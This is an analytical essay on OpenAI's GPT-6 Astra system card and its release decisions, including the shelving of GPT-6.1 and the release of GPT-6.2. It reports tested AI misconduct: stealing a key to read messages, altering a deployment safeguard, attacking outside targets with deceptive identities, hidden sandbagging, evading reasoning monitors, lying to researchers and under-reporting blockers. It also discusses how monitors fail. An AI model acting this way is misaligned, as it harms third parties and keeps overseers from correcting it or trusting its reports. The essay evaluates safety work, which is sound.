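OpenAI seems to have been cautious in applying the capability threshold. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how Astra attacked a widely used browser without expert guidance. It took 29 hours to defeat a version that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 to defeat the official release. Astra also broke through the defenses of an operating system within 12 hours. Yet Irregular, a security company that tested Astra separately, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One of the two definitions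 of Critical requires working attacks on "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI could have argued that Astra was only at the High level and avoided weeks of delay.

### The evidence for releasing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released the model on September 3. OpenAI says an internal Safeguards Report informed both the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. The system card includes a public summary of the report. Much of the published evidence compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

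| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses hacking requests disguised to get past its training | 59% | 91.5% | OpenAI |
| Attacks a planted decoy instead of solving its assigned hacking task | 55.4% | 0% | OpenAI |
| Works around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% | OpenAI |
| Falsifies data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% | Apollo Research |
| Follows instructions about the form of its written reasoning | 48% | 93% | UK AISI |
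| Length of mathematics problem it can solve without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes | UK AISI |

Astra did better in the first four tests. The last two results are worrying because a model that can control its written reasoning, or do without it, is harder to monitor.

The refusal figures somewhat overstate Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, because OpenAI's attack programs had designed the requests to defeat earlier models. But half of the requests came from a program that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, so the model had not simply learned to recognize familiar tricks. With all the safeguards running, OpenAI's automated searches still found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, and the company added defenses against them. Four private testing organizations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. The card's account of jailbreak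 testing does not mention UK AISI, which had defeated GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round.

The limits on who could use Astra's most advanced security functions also matter greatly. In one set of tests, the version for ordinary users completed 2.4% of requests for code showing that a flaw could be exploited, while the version for vetted Daybreak Blue users completed 92%.

To assess misalignment, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. Astra was flagged for serious misbehavior 34 times, and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. In another, Astra altered a safeguard that blocked unreviewed software from going live. At Astra's rate, a million tasks would produce about 630 such flags, though OpenAI warns that the results do not directly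 measure what will happen outside the company.

A new monitor checks for this kind of behavior in customers' use of Astra, but it runs while the model works and doesn't approve each step first. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor may miss misbehavior and that harm can occur before it intervenes. For some requests from software developers, the monitor can send an alert but can't pause the task. *Path to Astra*'s second requirement was rapid detection and containment, but OpenAI had achieved only detection for these requests.

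### What outside testers found

UK AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts. It wrote malicious code for open-source projects, invented identities to deceive their developers, and made honest contributions first to win trust. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 attempts.

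This result is hard to reconcile with Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's decoy test. Both tests gave the model a chance to attack something outside its assignment, but OpenAI had planted its decoys in the test equipment, whereas UK AISI's targets appeared to belong to strangers. OpenAI's own list of dangers includes unauthorized action against a live third party. In OpenAI's favor, UK AISI cautioned that Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and that it may attack only when it correctly believes that nothing is real. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly called parts of their environment simulated. UK AISI published its own post on the attacks on September 28, after the system card had reported them.

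Apollo Research had three days to test a nearly final version of Astra. The model falsified far less data than its predecessor, but at the highest reasoning setting it stated in 50.6% of samples that it was being evaluated. Given that rate and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehavior was not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. UK AISI also ran short of time and could not finish testing how well monitors would work when Astra carried out long tasks.

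On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the card to stress that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not prove the model reliable outside those tests. OpenAI deserves credit for the correction, but it would have been more useful at launch to readers deciding whether to trust Astra.

### A better-behaved model that is harder to watch

The most serious weakness in the case for release concerns Astra's written reasoning. OpenAI told the model to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform secretly.

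Monitors that can also see a model's actions are much better at catching sabotage. In one test, Astra almost never got past such a monitor when OpenAI had set it to catch as much as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice was less reliable, and sometimes failed to give an act of sabotage a high enough priority to call in the security team.

OpenAI released the model anyway because it regards alignment, not monitoring, as the main protection, and Astra violated restrictions less often than its predecessor. It also noted that most of the worrying results came from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitors. In one exception, a version of the decoy test, OpenAI ordered Astra to attack the decoy and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but did not tell it to evade the monitor. Astra wrote much less, and the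 monitor caught fewer of its attacks.

OpenAI tried to account for the possibility that Astra behaves well only when it recognizes a test. It removed every task from its replay of employees' tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. This is useful evidence, but the filter can detect only awareness that a model writes down, and Astra writes down less of its thinking.

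In *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a LessWrong commentator accepts that Astra is at the Critical level but thinks several of the card's claims go beyond the evidence, including the claim that Astra cannot hide reasoning inside unrelated text. The commentator also suspects that some of the improved behavior is a warning sign. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports concern that the model's design could make future agents harder to monitor. OpenAI was "quite confident" that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but was still looking for the cause.

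OpenAI promised not to accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit", which it did not specify, unless it had new ways to show that good behavior carries over to new situations.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests.

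*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report on those internal tests. The model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, where such faults do the most damage.

This decision is the best public evidence that a safety review at OpenAI can stop a launch. The company had been releasing models rapidly and gave up one that was weeks from release. The decision also fits the principle in OpenAI's proposals for national AI rules that meeting safety bars should come before growth in capability.

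What the decision not to release the model shows about the reviewers' power depends on who made it. If the Safety Advisory Group recommended against release and persuaded a reluctant chief executive, the process worked under pressure. If the leadership had already lost confidence in the model, the group didn't have to persuade anyone. The public explanation doesn't make clear which happened or how close the call was. The words "didn't quite" suggest a narrow miss, but the reported behavior sounds like a clear failure.

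The 2025 framework sets no pass mark for alignment tests. After the break-in, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model like Astra must pass before employees can use it widely, and it may have applied something similar to the planned release. Publishing the pass marks would let outsiders check whether later models meet them.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests it more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked its work. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions in its coding product by adding instructions, but the model itself still has the tendency.

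The system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had warned about this trend in September but had not said how much worse it would let the problem get. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra stayed within OpenAI's limit or whether OpenAI relied on new evidence of alignment instead.

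In *Managing frontier AI risk*, also published in November, OpenAI wrote that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 supports that. But the three decisions would also fit a more modest rule, under which OpenAI may release a new model if it behaves about as well as the last one released. GPT-6 Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.1 reportedly behaved badly, and GPT-6.2 roughly matched GPT-6. This rule is inferred from the results and does not appear in OpenAI's framework.

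Such a rule would keep safeguards from getting worse, and it is easier to apply than an estimate of catastrophic risk. But risk could still rise as models become more capable. Suppose, for illustration, that without safeguards Model M would add 4.0 in 1,000 to the yearly risk and its successor would add 8.0. If both models' safeguards have a bypass share of 10%, Model M adds 0.4 in 1,000 and its successor adds 0.8, which exceeds the limit of 0.5 even though the safeguards are equally good.
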